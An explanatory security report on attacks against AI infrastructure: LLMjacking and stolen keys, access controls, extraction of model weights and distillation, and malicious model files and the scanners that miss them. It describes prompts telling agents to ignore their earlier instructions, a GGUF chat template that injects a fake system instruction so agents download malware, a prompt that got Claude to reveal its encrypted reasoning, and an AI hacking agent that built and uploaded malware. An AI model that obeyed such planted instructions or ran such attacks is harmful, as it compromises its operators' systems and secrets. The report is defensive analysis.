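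Attackers also used CVE-2026-59822, a LiteLLM flaw that Wiz had discovered. When LiteLLM's MCP gateway failed to validate a caller's token, it created an unrestricted user instead of rejecting the request, so any token worked. On decoys that still had LiteLLM's default master key, attackers logged in with it and asked the model for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helps them decide whether to steal the provider key, use the model for free or move on.

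Zenity recorded almost 3,000 attempts to obtain keys through a form of server-side request forgery. LiteLLM has an endpoint for testing the connection to a model provider, and the test sends the provider's key with the request. The attackers changed the destination to their own server, so a vulnerable gateway would have sent them the key. LiteLLM's developers had tried to fix this vulnerability once before (CVE-2024-6587), but attackers found a way around the patch.

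Some attackers used prompts to attack AI agents. On decoys that imitated agent software, Wiz saw commands that contacted the attacker's server. If an agent ran one, the attacker knew it could run others. Successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz did not capture the prompts, but inferred from published examples that the attackers told the agents to ignore their earlier instructions.

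Attackers now also use their own AI agents. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* describes how Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, caught people using an open-source AI tool to hunt for keys in LiteLLM and in Dify, another kind of AI application. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports that one agent carried out an attempted break-in on MadPot in under 13 minutes, with almost no human help. MadPot also recorded a roughly 800% increase in attempts on AI systems over six months. The number of attackers may have grown by much less, because one person with an automated tool can make thousands of attempts.

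### What can't a decoy measure?

A decoy has no customers or confidential prompts, so it cannot show how many companies attackers have broken into or how much those companies lost. It mostly catches people who scan the whole internet. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, found scanners sending correctly formed MCP opening messages to a server that ran no AI services at all. An attacker who picks one company and logs in with an employee's stolen password never connects to a decoy. Decoy studies therefore probably give too much weight to crude attacks relative to targeted ones.

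Most of the companies that run these decoys also sell protection. Zenity writes that it builds its product's detection rules directly from what its decoys record. Selling protection gives the companies an incentive to count attacks generously, though it is no reason to doubt the logs themselves. GreyNoise's "attack sessions", for example, include 32,716 prompts that consist only of the word "hi".

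Microsoft's three cases show what intruders did on real systems, but they are too few to show how common such break-ins are.

### How does LLMjacking make money?

The simplest way to profit from LLMjacking, a term Sysdig coined in 2024, is to save money. One group ran a system of five AI agents on one of Zenity's decoys after using up its paid credits with a provider. The group's error logs showed that it had configured its system to use the decoy as a backup for when its usual service failed.

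Using someone else's server also helps attackers hack anonymously. Zenity Labs (2026) caught three operators using its decoy servers to power hacking tools. One of them pointed an autonomous agent at a French online shop and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. If the server had been real, its owner would have unknowingly helped attack a stranger.

Other attackers sell the access. In Operation Bizarre Bazaar, as Cohen and Fogel describe it, one set of machines scanned the internet for open servers, a second set tested the servers found, and a marketplace sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. The marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. The tests typically came two to eight hours after public scans. This timing is consistent with an operation that watches scan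 results for new servers, but it is weak evidence on its own because anyone can read those results.

If a customer pays a seller with stolen keys $50 for work that a provider would charge $100 for, the seller keeps nearly all of the $50 and the victim gets a bill for $100. The seller can also offer unlimited use, since heavy customers cost the seller nothing. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that a service called Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, and that Google believes the service runs on stolen keys.

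Sellers need a steady supply of stolen keys because owners revoke them, and thieves test new ones quickly. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes planting fake AWS keys in files on a small group of decoys. Over six days, one operator stole 53 keys and tried each one on Amazon's cheapest generative model within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator disguised the script as AI companies' web crawlers, changing its name from request to request so that the scan looked like many visitors.

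The account owner gets the bill for the attackers' usage. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) is the best source on the size of these bills because it draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. In some of them, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. According to David, some victims' charges reached $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access. The victims were in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and included banks and other financial companies, retailers, and technology and transport companies (Sugue, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, 2026).

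In 2024, CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate* had already cited Sysdig's estimate that attackers could cost a victim $100,000 a day by using the most expensive models. By 2026, some companies had received such charges. They are probably among the worst cases, because a company that loses a few hundred dollars to a leaked key is unlikely to hire Mandiant.

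## What does access control on a model API prevent?

Access control keeps strangers from using a model and limits the damage from a stolen key. It cannot stop an authorized customer from using the model's answers to train a copy. A request to a well-protected server passes through five controls in order: network isolation, authentication, authorization, rate and spending limits, and logging.

### From the network to the log

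**Network isolation** determines which machines can connect. If an operator puts a gateway on a private network, strangers who scan the internet won't find it. Isolation doesn't stop server-side request forgery, which attackers used against MLflow.

Access control should cover outgoing connections too. The intruders in the LiteLLM gateway sent the keys they found to their own server, and a firewall could have blocked that transfer. Microsoft advises operators to block outgoing traffic by default and allow connections only to the model providers and other services that the gateway needs. It also recommends logging domain name lookups, since attackers can encode data in the names.

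**Authentication** identifies the caller, usually by checking an API key. Requiring a login would have kept strangers from deleting models on the open Ollama servers. Authentication doesn't stop a thief who has a valid key, and some flaws let attackers bypass it.

**Authorization** determines whether a caller may take a particular action on a particular object. The most useful division is between inference endpoints, which return a model's answers, and administrative endpoints, which change the server or reveal how it is set up. Only 64 of the 158 endpoints that Hou and colleagues collected handle ordinary work with text, images and audio. Another 28 load, list, inspect or delete models, 19 handle files, and 16 manage programming sessions and computing clusters. A customer service chatbot might need one or two of the 64. If the chatbot's key works only on those, someone who steals the key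 can't use it to delete a model or upload the model elsewhere.

The server also has to check whether the user may access the specific model they request. An employee who may use the company's general model shouldn't automatically be able to use one that the legal department trained on its contracts. But correct permissions don't prevent every leak between users. Servers such as vLLM can share stored intermediate results among users to save computing time. Hou and colleagues cite an attack, PROMPT-PEEK, in which the attacker sends only prompts that the server allows and reconstructs other people's prompts from patterns in how the server uses these stored results.

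**Rate limits** cap the number of requests in a given time, and **spending limits** cap the bill. Either can stop a thief with one key from running up huge charges. They protect secrets much less well, because a single request may be enough to read a confidential document. A caller with thousands of accounts also gets thousands of times the limit.

**Logging** lets the operator notice and stop a continuing attack, though it blocks nothing by itself. Microsoft suggests looking for combinations of events, such as a gateway that starts a command line, reads secrets and then contacts an unfamiliar address. Any one of these alone might be an administrator at work. Logs do little against a theft that takes a few minutes, beyond helping the operator work out afterwards which keys to replace.

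### What does a leaked key cost?

Suppose ten teams at a company each spend about $2,000 a month through a gateway, and all use its master key. On Friday evening someone accidentally publishes the key. If a thief spends $100,000 a day, as in the worst cases Google reported, and nobody notices for 60 hours, the company loses $250,000. It then has to cancel the key, which cuts off all ten teams.

Now suppose each team has its own key with a monthly cap of $3,000. If one team's key leaks after the team has spent $1,000 that month, the thief can spend at most $2,000. That team loses access until it gets a new key, while the other nine keep working. The log also shows which team's key leaked.

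A cap on the shared key would help less. It would have to be at least $20,000 to cover the teams' normal work, and a thief could spend all of it. LiteLLM's master key also has administrator rights, so a thief could use it to issue more keys.

Microsoft recommends this arrangement, with virtual keys and spending limits for each team. These keys are scoped, meaning that each one works only for certain purposes. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is that people and programs should have only the access they need. Microsoft applies the same principle to the gateway, recommending that it run under its own account and access only the parts of the database it uses. These restrictions would not have fully protected the LiteLLM gateway in Microsoft's investigation, because the intruders copied the tables of models and virtual keys, which a gateway needs to read.

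Team caps also don't stop someone who steals the provider keys behind the gateway, because the thief can call the provider directly. The company therefore needs a spending limit on its provider account too. Microsoft advises keeping provider keys in a separate secret store rather than in the running gateway's settings, where the intruders looked for them.

Key rotation means regularly replacing keys and cancelling the old ones. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals used a stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Weekly rotation would have cut that to seven days at most. Rotation doesn't help while an intruder's code is still on the server, as in the RAGFlow break-in, so the company has to clean or rebuild the server before replacing the keys.

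### How can a customer copy a model from its answers?

A paying customer can pass all five controls and still rebuild all or part of a model from its answers. This is called query extraction. In the simplest method, the customer sends a large number of prompts, saves the responses, and trains a "student" model to respond in the same way. AI companies use the same method, called distillation, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

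Distillation copies what a model can do but not its weights, and the student's weights may be nothing like the original's. The student can still be valuable, since a competitor who wants a good coding model doesn't care whether the weights match.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did something different and recovered actual weights from commercial models. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a prompt x, it first computes a list of numbers h(x), called the hidden state. It then multiplies this by a matrix W, its last layer of weights, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

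logits = W h(x)

These scores are called logits, and the model converts them into probabilities. W has one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden state. The number of columns is the model's hidden width. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens but the hidden width is only 4,096. Every list of 32,000 logits is therefore a combination of the same 4,096 columns, so all of the lists lie in a subspace with 4,096 dimensions.

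An attacker can find this dimension by counting how many of the lists are independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. This count is called the rank. Take a tiny model with four tokens in its vocabulary, and suppose that three prompts give these logits:

- (1, 0, 1, 2)
- (0, 1, 1, 1)
- (1, 1, 2, 3)

The third list is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2. If more prompts also give only combinations of the first two lists, the attacker can conclude that the hidden width is 2.

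The attacker can use the first two lists as the columns of W, and each response then corresponds to a hidden state of two numbers. But the first and third lists would work just as well, because subtracting the first from the third gives the second. The responses cannot show which columns the model really uses. In general, for any invertible matrix G,

(W G)(G⁻¹ h(x)) = W h(x)

so an attacker recovers W only up to an invertible change of basis.

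Computers round numbers, so the lists are never exactly dependent. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular values, which measure how far the lists spread out in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these suddenly drop to almost nothing. They tested this on six open models whose widths they knew, and for five of them the result was within one of the true width. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

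Commercial APIs did not return complete logits. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but its "logit bias" setting let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push other tokens into the top five, four at a time, and compared each with a reference token. They then subtracted the known bias to get the difference between each token's logit and the reference token's. By repeating this, they could reconstruct the full list of logits.

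"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports recovering, with OpenAI's permission, the whole last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. The researchers also found the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 for $200 and $800, but OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths. They estimated that extracting the last layer of the cheaper version would cost about $2,000, but did not extract it.

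OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing only the log-probabilities would not have blocked it, because Carlini and colleagues could still work out the logits from the bias setting and the model's choice of token, with about 15 times as many queries.

The stolen last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 7B, it would be about 2% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that the shape of the responses can also reveal a bottleneck in the layer below, but this only gives information about the architecture and doesn't recover that layer's weights.

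### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

Distillation is the bigger commercial threat. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on answers from its model, Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers. The figures for Zhipu and Xiaomi come from a summary of that report, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

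| Accused company | Published | Period | Exchanges, more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
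| Zhipu (Z.AI) | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The periods differ too much for a ranking. It is also unclear how much of the increase in Alibaba's figure since June came from new activity and how much from Anthropic getting better at recognising Alibaba's accounts.

Anthropic based its February accusations on network addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

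In the September report, Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then used the results to train its Qwen models. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and collected exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. Some contained working passwords and other confidential data, so if this is true, the companies also exposed their customers' secrets to Anthropic.

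The evidence is detailed, but outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's logs. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports US export controls on chips, arguing that distillation strengthens the case for them.

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They named six companies and said the targets included GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude. Parts of the advisory are careless. It says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out early that year. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied, though OpenAI gives away that model's weights. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but the published counts of exchanges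 don't establish that, because they don't show how much a model improved from training on those exchanges.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to the false identities, stolen payment details and secrecy, which the ministry's argument doesn't address. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on the June accusation. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese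 AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

### Do the defences work, and who pays for them?

**Rate limits** do little against a campaign with thousands of accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. A developer with a few coding agents could send as many, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop some of the best customers.

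**Hiding logits** works well against the attack by Carlini and colleagues but does nothing against distillation, which needs only the text of the answers. It also takes useful features away from honest developers, such as logit bias, which they use to control a model's output. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead let developers ban specific tokens, which would preserve some of this control and still prevent the attack.

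Providers also hide the model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers, because a student model learns more from those steps than from the answer alone. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which a student trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning evidently makes the student weaker, but a competitor can still train a capable model without it.

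The Claude API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and developers send it back with the next request so that Claude can continue its work. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these encrypted blocks, put them into new conversations, and got Claude to turn them back into readable text. This method did not require breaking the encryption, because Claude could read the blocks and be prompted to repeat their contents.

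According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now returns an error unless a reasoning block comes back with exactly the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it, so distillers can't simply move their collection to a new account after a ban. On several models, the check on earlier messages applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, so distillers can avoid it by using older accounts. The check also affects honest developers, because many programs shorten the earlier part of a long conversation to save space. Their developers now have to rewrite them or discard the reasoning, which can make Claude generate significantly more text at the customer's expense.

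**Account checks** raise the cost of each fake account. Anthropic has tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups because distillers often posed as them. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Some resellers use API keys stolen from real companies, and those accounts pass any identity check because they are genuine. Distillers can also buy saved conversations from resellers without needing an account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers these purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

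**Monitoring** means looking for patterns across many accounts. A single request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations of it from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that try to recognise and block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. 许 gives their false positive rate as under 0.1%. A company that sends a million requests a month could still have up to 1,000 of them wrongly blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that these classifiers block, including those blocked by mistake.

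The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which would spoil their training data. A customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. In June, Anthropic tried similar hidden interventions against people using Claude to develop competing models, rather than against distillation. Willison (2026) quotes its estimate that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A day later, Willison quoted Anthropic's apology, in which it called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the interventions visible.

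Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. This figure can only cover the extraction that Anthropic detects, so it may leave out conversations that distillers buy from resellers. The defences have also cost Anthropic what it calls meaningful revenue, because it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from paying distillers. A provider that needs the money has less reason to do the same, and distillers can switch to its models.

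## How can a downloaded model run an attacker's code?

Access control protects a server from people who send it requests, but not from code that arrives with a model, because the operator downloads the model on purpose and the operator's own software runs the code. Attackers have put code in the weights file, in Python files beside it and in unused space after the weights. They have also used a model's prompt template to get people or AI agents to run the code.

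### A pickle file is a small program

PyTorch, a popular framework for building and running models, adopted Python's pickle format in 2018. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) say in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that this effectively made pickle the industry standard.

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. When a program loads the file, Python carries out the instructions in order and keeps the unfinished pieces in a pile called a stack. Here is a harmless example in plain English:

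1. Fetch the function `print`.
2. Put the text "Hello from the model file" on the stack.
3. Wrap the text up as the input for a function.
4. Call the function with that input.
5. Stop.

Loading this file prints the line on the screen, even though the user only meant to open a model. If the first instruction instead fetched the function that passes commands to the operating system, the text could be any command the attacker chose. The file could then rebuild a working model, and the user might notice nothing wrong.

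Pickle allows function calls because Python needs them to rebuild some objects. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that keeps its weights in another file, so loading the model means calling the function that reads that file. Python runs a malicious call in the same way.

Researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, and Kellas and colleagues report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the security company ReversingLabs found some that opened a "reverse shell", a connection through which the victim's machine takes commands from the attacker. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another such model from March 2026, which consisted of a 10.2 KB pickle file, far too small to hold the language model it claimed to be. People downloaded it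 108 times in three days, and Hugging Face's scanners had either reported no issue or not finished scanning it.

New models use pickle much less than old ones. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories (model folders) with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories that were equally popular but less than a year old. But older models are still heavily used, and many publishers have added a safer copy of the weights while leaving the pickle file next to it, where a program may still load it.

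### Python files that come with the model

A new type of model may need code that the usual libraries don't include yet, so Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, can run Python files from the model's own repository. It runs the files named in the model's configuration file if the user has set the `trust_remote_code` option to true. The code runs before the library reads any weights, so a malicious repository doesn't need to contain a model.

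This safeguard also depends on the library checking the option correctly. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models. The flaws let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

Some attackers ask the user to run a script. In May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and published it under a similar name with a script called loader.py. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script fetched and ran a program that steals data from Windows computers. No setting in a model library can prevent this, because the user runs the script directly.

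### Templates and hidden data in GGUF files

People who run language models on their own computers usually download them as GGUF files. A GGUF file contains a header, descriptive data, a table of the weight tensors, and the weights themselves, in that order.

The descriptive data includes a chat template, a short program in a language called Jinja. Before each reply, the template combines the user's messages, the earlier answers and any standing instructions into the single text that the model processes. Whoever writes the template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. But llama.cpp and similar programs run the template in a restricted engine that can't reach the operating system, so the attacker has to use the template to get a person or an AI agent to run the commands.

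In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), a report for the security project Malspark, Düzgün found attackers trying both. The account timdedid had published three models with a template that responded to a trigger phrase in the user's message by adding a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The instruction was aimed at AI agents with permission to run commands. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the phrase as "What is", which begins many ordinary questions.

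The other account, Mir2k, targeted people. Its two models had a template that contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language, in the hope that the user would copy and run it. The line would extract a program from the model file and start it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency.

Mir2k had hidden this program after the last tensor. The table in a GGUF file gives the position and size of each tensor, so llama.cpp knows where the weights end. If they end at byte 5,000,000,000 but the file continues for another 11 million bytes, llama.cpp ignores the extra bytes without warning, and the model works normally. The hidden program does nothing until someone extracts it, which is why Mir2k also needed the template.

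Researchers had already demonstrated both parts of this attack. In July 2025, Pillar Security showed that instructions could be hidden in GGUF templates, and in 2021 the EvilModel project hid malware in a model's weights. Düzgün found no earlier public report that combined a program stored after the last tensor with a template that the attacker activates later.

### Which formats close which routes?

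| Route | Pickle | safetensors | GGUF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code runs as the weights load | Open | Closed | Closed, unless the loading software has a flaw |
| Python files beside the weights | Open if the user allows them | Open if the user allows them | llama.cpp doesn't run them, but a user might |
| Malicious chat template | Open, in a separate file | Open, in a separate file | Open, inside the model file |
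| Program after the last tensor | Unnecessary, since the file can run code | Closed | Open |

A safetensors file contains only numbers and simple metadata, so it has no instructions for the loader to run. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits have supported the format's reputation for security. The loader also rejects any file that its tensors don't fill exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end. Someone could still hide code in the numbers, as EvilModel did by changing the lowest bits of the weights, but another program would have to extract and run it.

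None of this protects users from the other files in the repository. A model with safetensors weights still has a configuration file, which can name malicious Python files, and usually a chat template. The safetensors format is therefore not a reason to turn on `trust_remote_code`.

### Three campaigns in the autumn of 2026

In October, the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker passed them off as small test versions of Qwen2, an Alibaba model, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026). The targets were people who run models on servers with graphics processors, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency.

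The attack depended entirely on `trust_remote_code`. The most popular repository contained a script but no neural network. The script installed a miner, disguised it as a system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a reverse shell, so deleting the miner might still leave an intruder on the server.

Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but not for malicious behaviour in ordinary Python code. Hugging Face deleted the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

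On 24 November, a new account published what it called a tuned version of Meta's Llama model. The security company JFrog found that the files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI hacking agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded the files, then tested the program on its own machine 14 seconds later. The program sent the agent's API key, database password and list of tasks to a Hugging Face repository, where JFrog could read them.

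This first model contained three routes for running an attacker's code. The first was pickle files, and PyTorch's default settings have blocked files like these since version 2.6. The second was a chat template written to break out of Jinja and run code on the server. The transformers library prevents this by running templates in a restricted environment, but some inference servers use ordinary Jinja and would be vulnerable. Only the third route, custom Python files, got past both defaults, and it required the user to turn on `trust_remote_code`.

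Five hours later the account published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Stealing data through Hugging Face itself was clever because a model server normally has to connect there. ThreatRoundup suggests letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

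Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found the five malicious GGUF models from timdedid and Mir2k. By the next day, the models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Mir2k had created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected to be released soon. The account uploaded its two models with clean templates, then replaced the templates with malicious ones on the day of the scan.

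Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. On the same day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Ollama's model library still offered one of timdedid's files under another name. The hashes matched, and Ollama's page showed 173 downloads.

### How many downloads led to infections?

Hugging Face recorded 2,428 downloads of these models. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the report gives only the download count. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be zero, since loading one of the files does not infect a computer. Mir2k's two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and copies from before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that gives users the command to start it. Anyone who downloaded a later copy would still have had to paste the command into PowerShell on a Windows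 computer. The other 482 downloads were dangerous only to people who had connected the model to an agent that could run commands.

The fake Qwen2 models probably infected a larger share of the people who downloaded them, because a server with `trust_remote_code` on ran the malware as soon as someone loaded the model. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Pluto Security warns against reading this as a count of infected servers, but it found direct evidence that the malware worked. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, began mining at the same moment. They stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

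Attackers can also inflate download counts to make a model look trustworthy. The copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers suspect the figures were artificial. Counts can also understate the number of users, because many companies keep internal copies of models from a hub, so one download may supply a whole office.

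### What do five detections in 3.27 million show?

Five malicious repositories in 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000, but that rate makes Hugging Face sound safer than it should, because Düzgün's method looked for suspicious chat templates and for data after the last tensor, and only GGUF files can have the second problem. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives the number of GGUF repositories as 226,310, which makes the rate about one in 45,000.

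Neither check would detect a malicious pickle or Python file, or a backdoor in the weights. One copy of the fake Qwen2 models was still online when Antipov wrote about them on 31 October. If it was still there on 26 November, Düzgün's checks would have missed it. The scan also covered only one day, and Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's 13 repositories two days earlier.

Searches for other kinds of malicious model have found higher rates. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) mentions one that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or one in 8,400, and another that found 14 among 12,793, or one in 900. Differences in how the researchers chose and tested the models could explain much of the gap.

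The five detections therefore show that these two GGUF tricks were very rare on Hugging Face in late November, but not how common malicious models are in general. They also show a gap in the hub's defences, because ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners didn't flag the files while they were online.

### Why do scanners get it wrong?

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without carrying them out, note which functions the file would import, and compare these with a list. ModelScan mainly uses a denylist of forbidden functions, while Fickling flags any file that uses a function outside its allowlist of permitted ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list and leaves the user to judge any function that is on neither.

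A denylist is incomplete because, although only a few Python functions run code directly, a huge number of others call those few, and any of them may be useful to an attacker. A scanner with a short allowlist instead flags a great many harmless models, because every machine-learning library has its own functions for rebuilding its models and developers keep adding more.

Some functions, such as `getattr`, don't belong on either list. `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. Models from the YOLO family, which recognise objects in pictures, often need it to load, but an attacker can use it to get hold of something dangerous. A scanner therefore has to examine how the file uses the function, not just its name.

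Qin and colleagues tested all three scanners on about 700 models in which they had found nothing malicious. PickleScan flagged 25.4% of the ones it could read, and Fickling flagged 99.6%. ModelScan flagged only 4.2% but could not read about 30% of the files. Hugging Face's own results also include false alarms. Among 8,859 pickle files from popular repositories, it marked 2,998 "caution", so a user who checked every warning would have to investigate about a third of the files. It marked another 21 "unsafe", all of which Qin and colleagues found to be harmless.

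Researchers have also found it easy to build malicious files that scanners miss. Liu and colleagues identified 22 ways in which five common frameworks load pickle data, and existing scanners completely missed 19 of them. They also found 133 functions that attackers could exploit, and 89% of these got past even the best scanner. In 2026, Pradhan and colleagues tested ten scanners, which their strongest attack evaded 63% of the time.

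These percentages come from attacks that experts designed to avoid detection, so they don't measure the share of real malicious files that scanners miss. Scanner developers also respond to published attacks. When Pradhan and colleagues tried one of Liu and colleagues' attacks on eight scanners and loaders, six detected it. Still, an attacker can test a file against the free scanners before uploading it, and has to succeed only once.

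### Safer ways to load a pickle file

Four alternatives don't depend on a fixed list of bad functions. The first is a **restricted loader**, which blocks any function call that isn't on its allowlist, whereas a scanner only gives a warning that the user can ignore. PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, is on by default. But Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models, and 15.4% contained at least one model that this loader would reject. Some library developers turn the loader off so that their users' models keep working, which leaves those users with only scanners for protection.

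Pradhan and colleagues also report that their strongest attack got past PyTorch's loader, and they believe it is the first to do so. The loader is still worth using because it blocks ordinary malicious files, such as those the AI agent published in November.

**PickleBall**, by Kellas and colleagues, analyses the source code of the library that made a model, works out which functions that library's models need, and allows only those. In a test on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, it loaded 79.8% of the harmless models and blocked all the malicious ones, while adding about 2.6% to the loading time. PyTorch's loader accepted 22% fewer of the same harmless models. Of the 51 harmless models PickleBall rejected, 36 were YOLO models. An attacker may also be able to do harm by combining allowed functions.

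The third alternative, **DITTO**, is a scanner that examines how a file uses each function. It uses the normal framework to find the pickle data, so it examines the same data that the user would load. It then works through the instructions, replacing any risky call with a placeholder and recording what the file would have done with the result. In one malicious model, this left two steps out of 258 that mattered. A language model then judges whether the remaining steps fit normal loading.

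Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones and missed none of the malicious ones. This is a large improvement, but they built the test set themselves, and 92 malicious files are too few to rule out a true miss rate of about 3%. An attacker who knows that DITTO uses a language model for the final decision could also try to manipulate that model's output with text in the file.

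| Tool | What it does | Problem with harmless models | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fickling | Warns | Flags 99.6% | About 700 models |
| PickleScan | Warns | Flags 25.4% | 697 models |
| ModelScan | Warns | Flags 4.2% of those it can read | About 500 models |
| DITTO | Warns | Flags 0.7% | 959 models |
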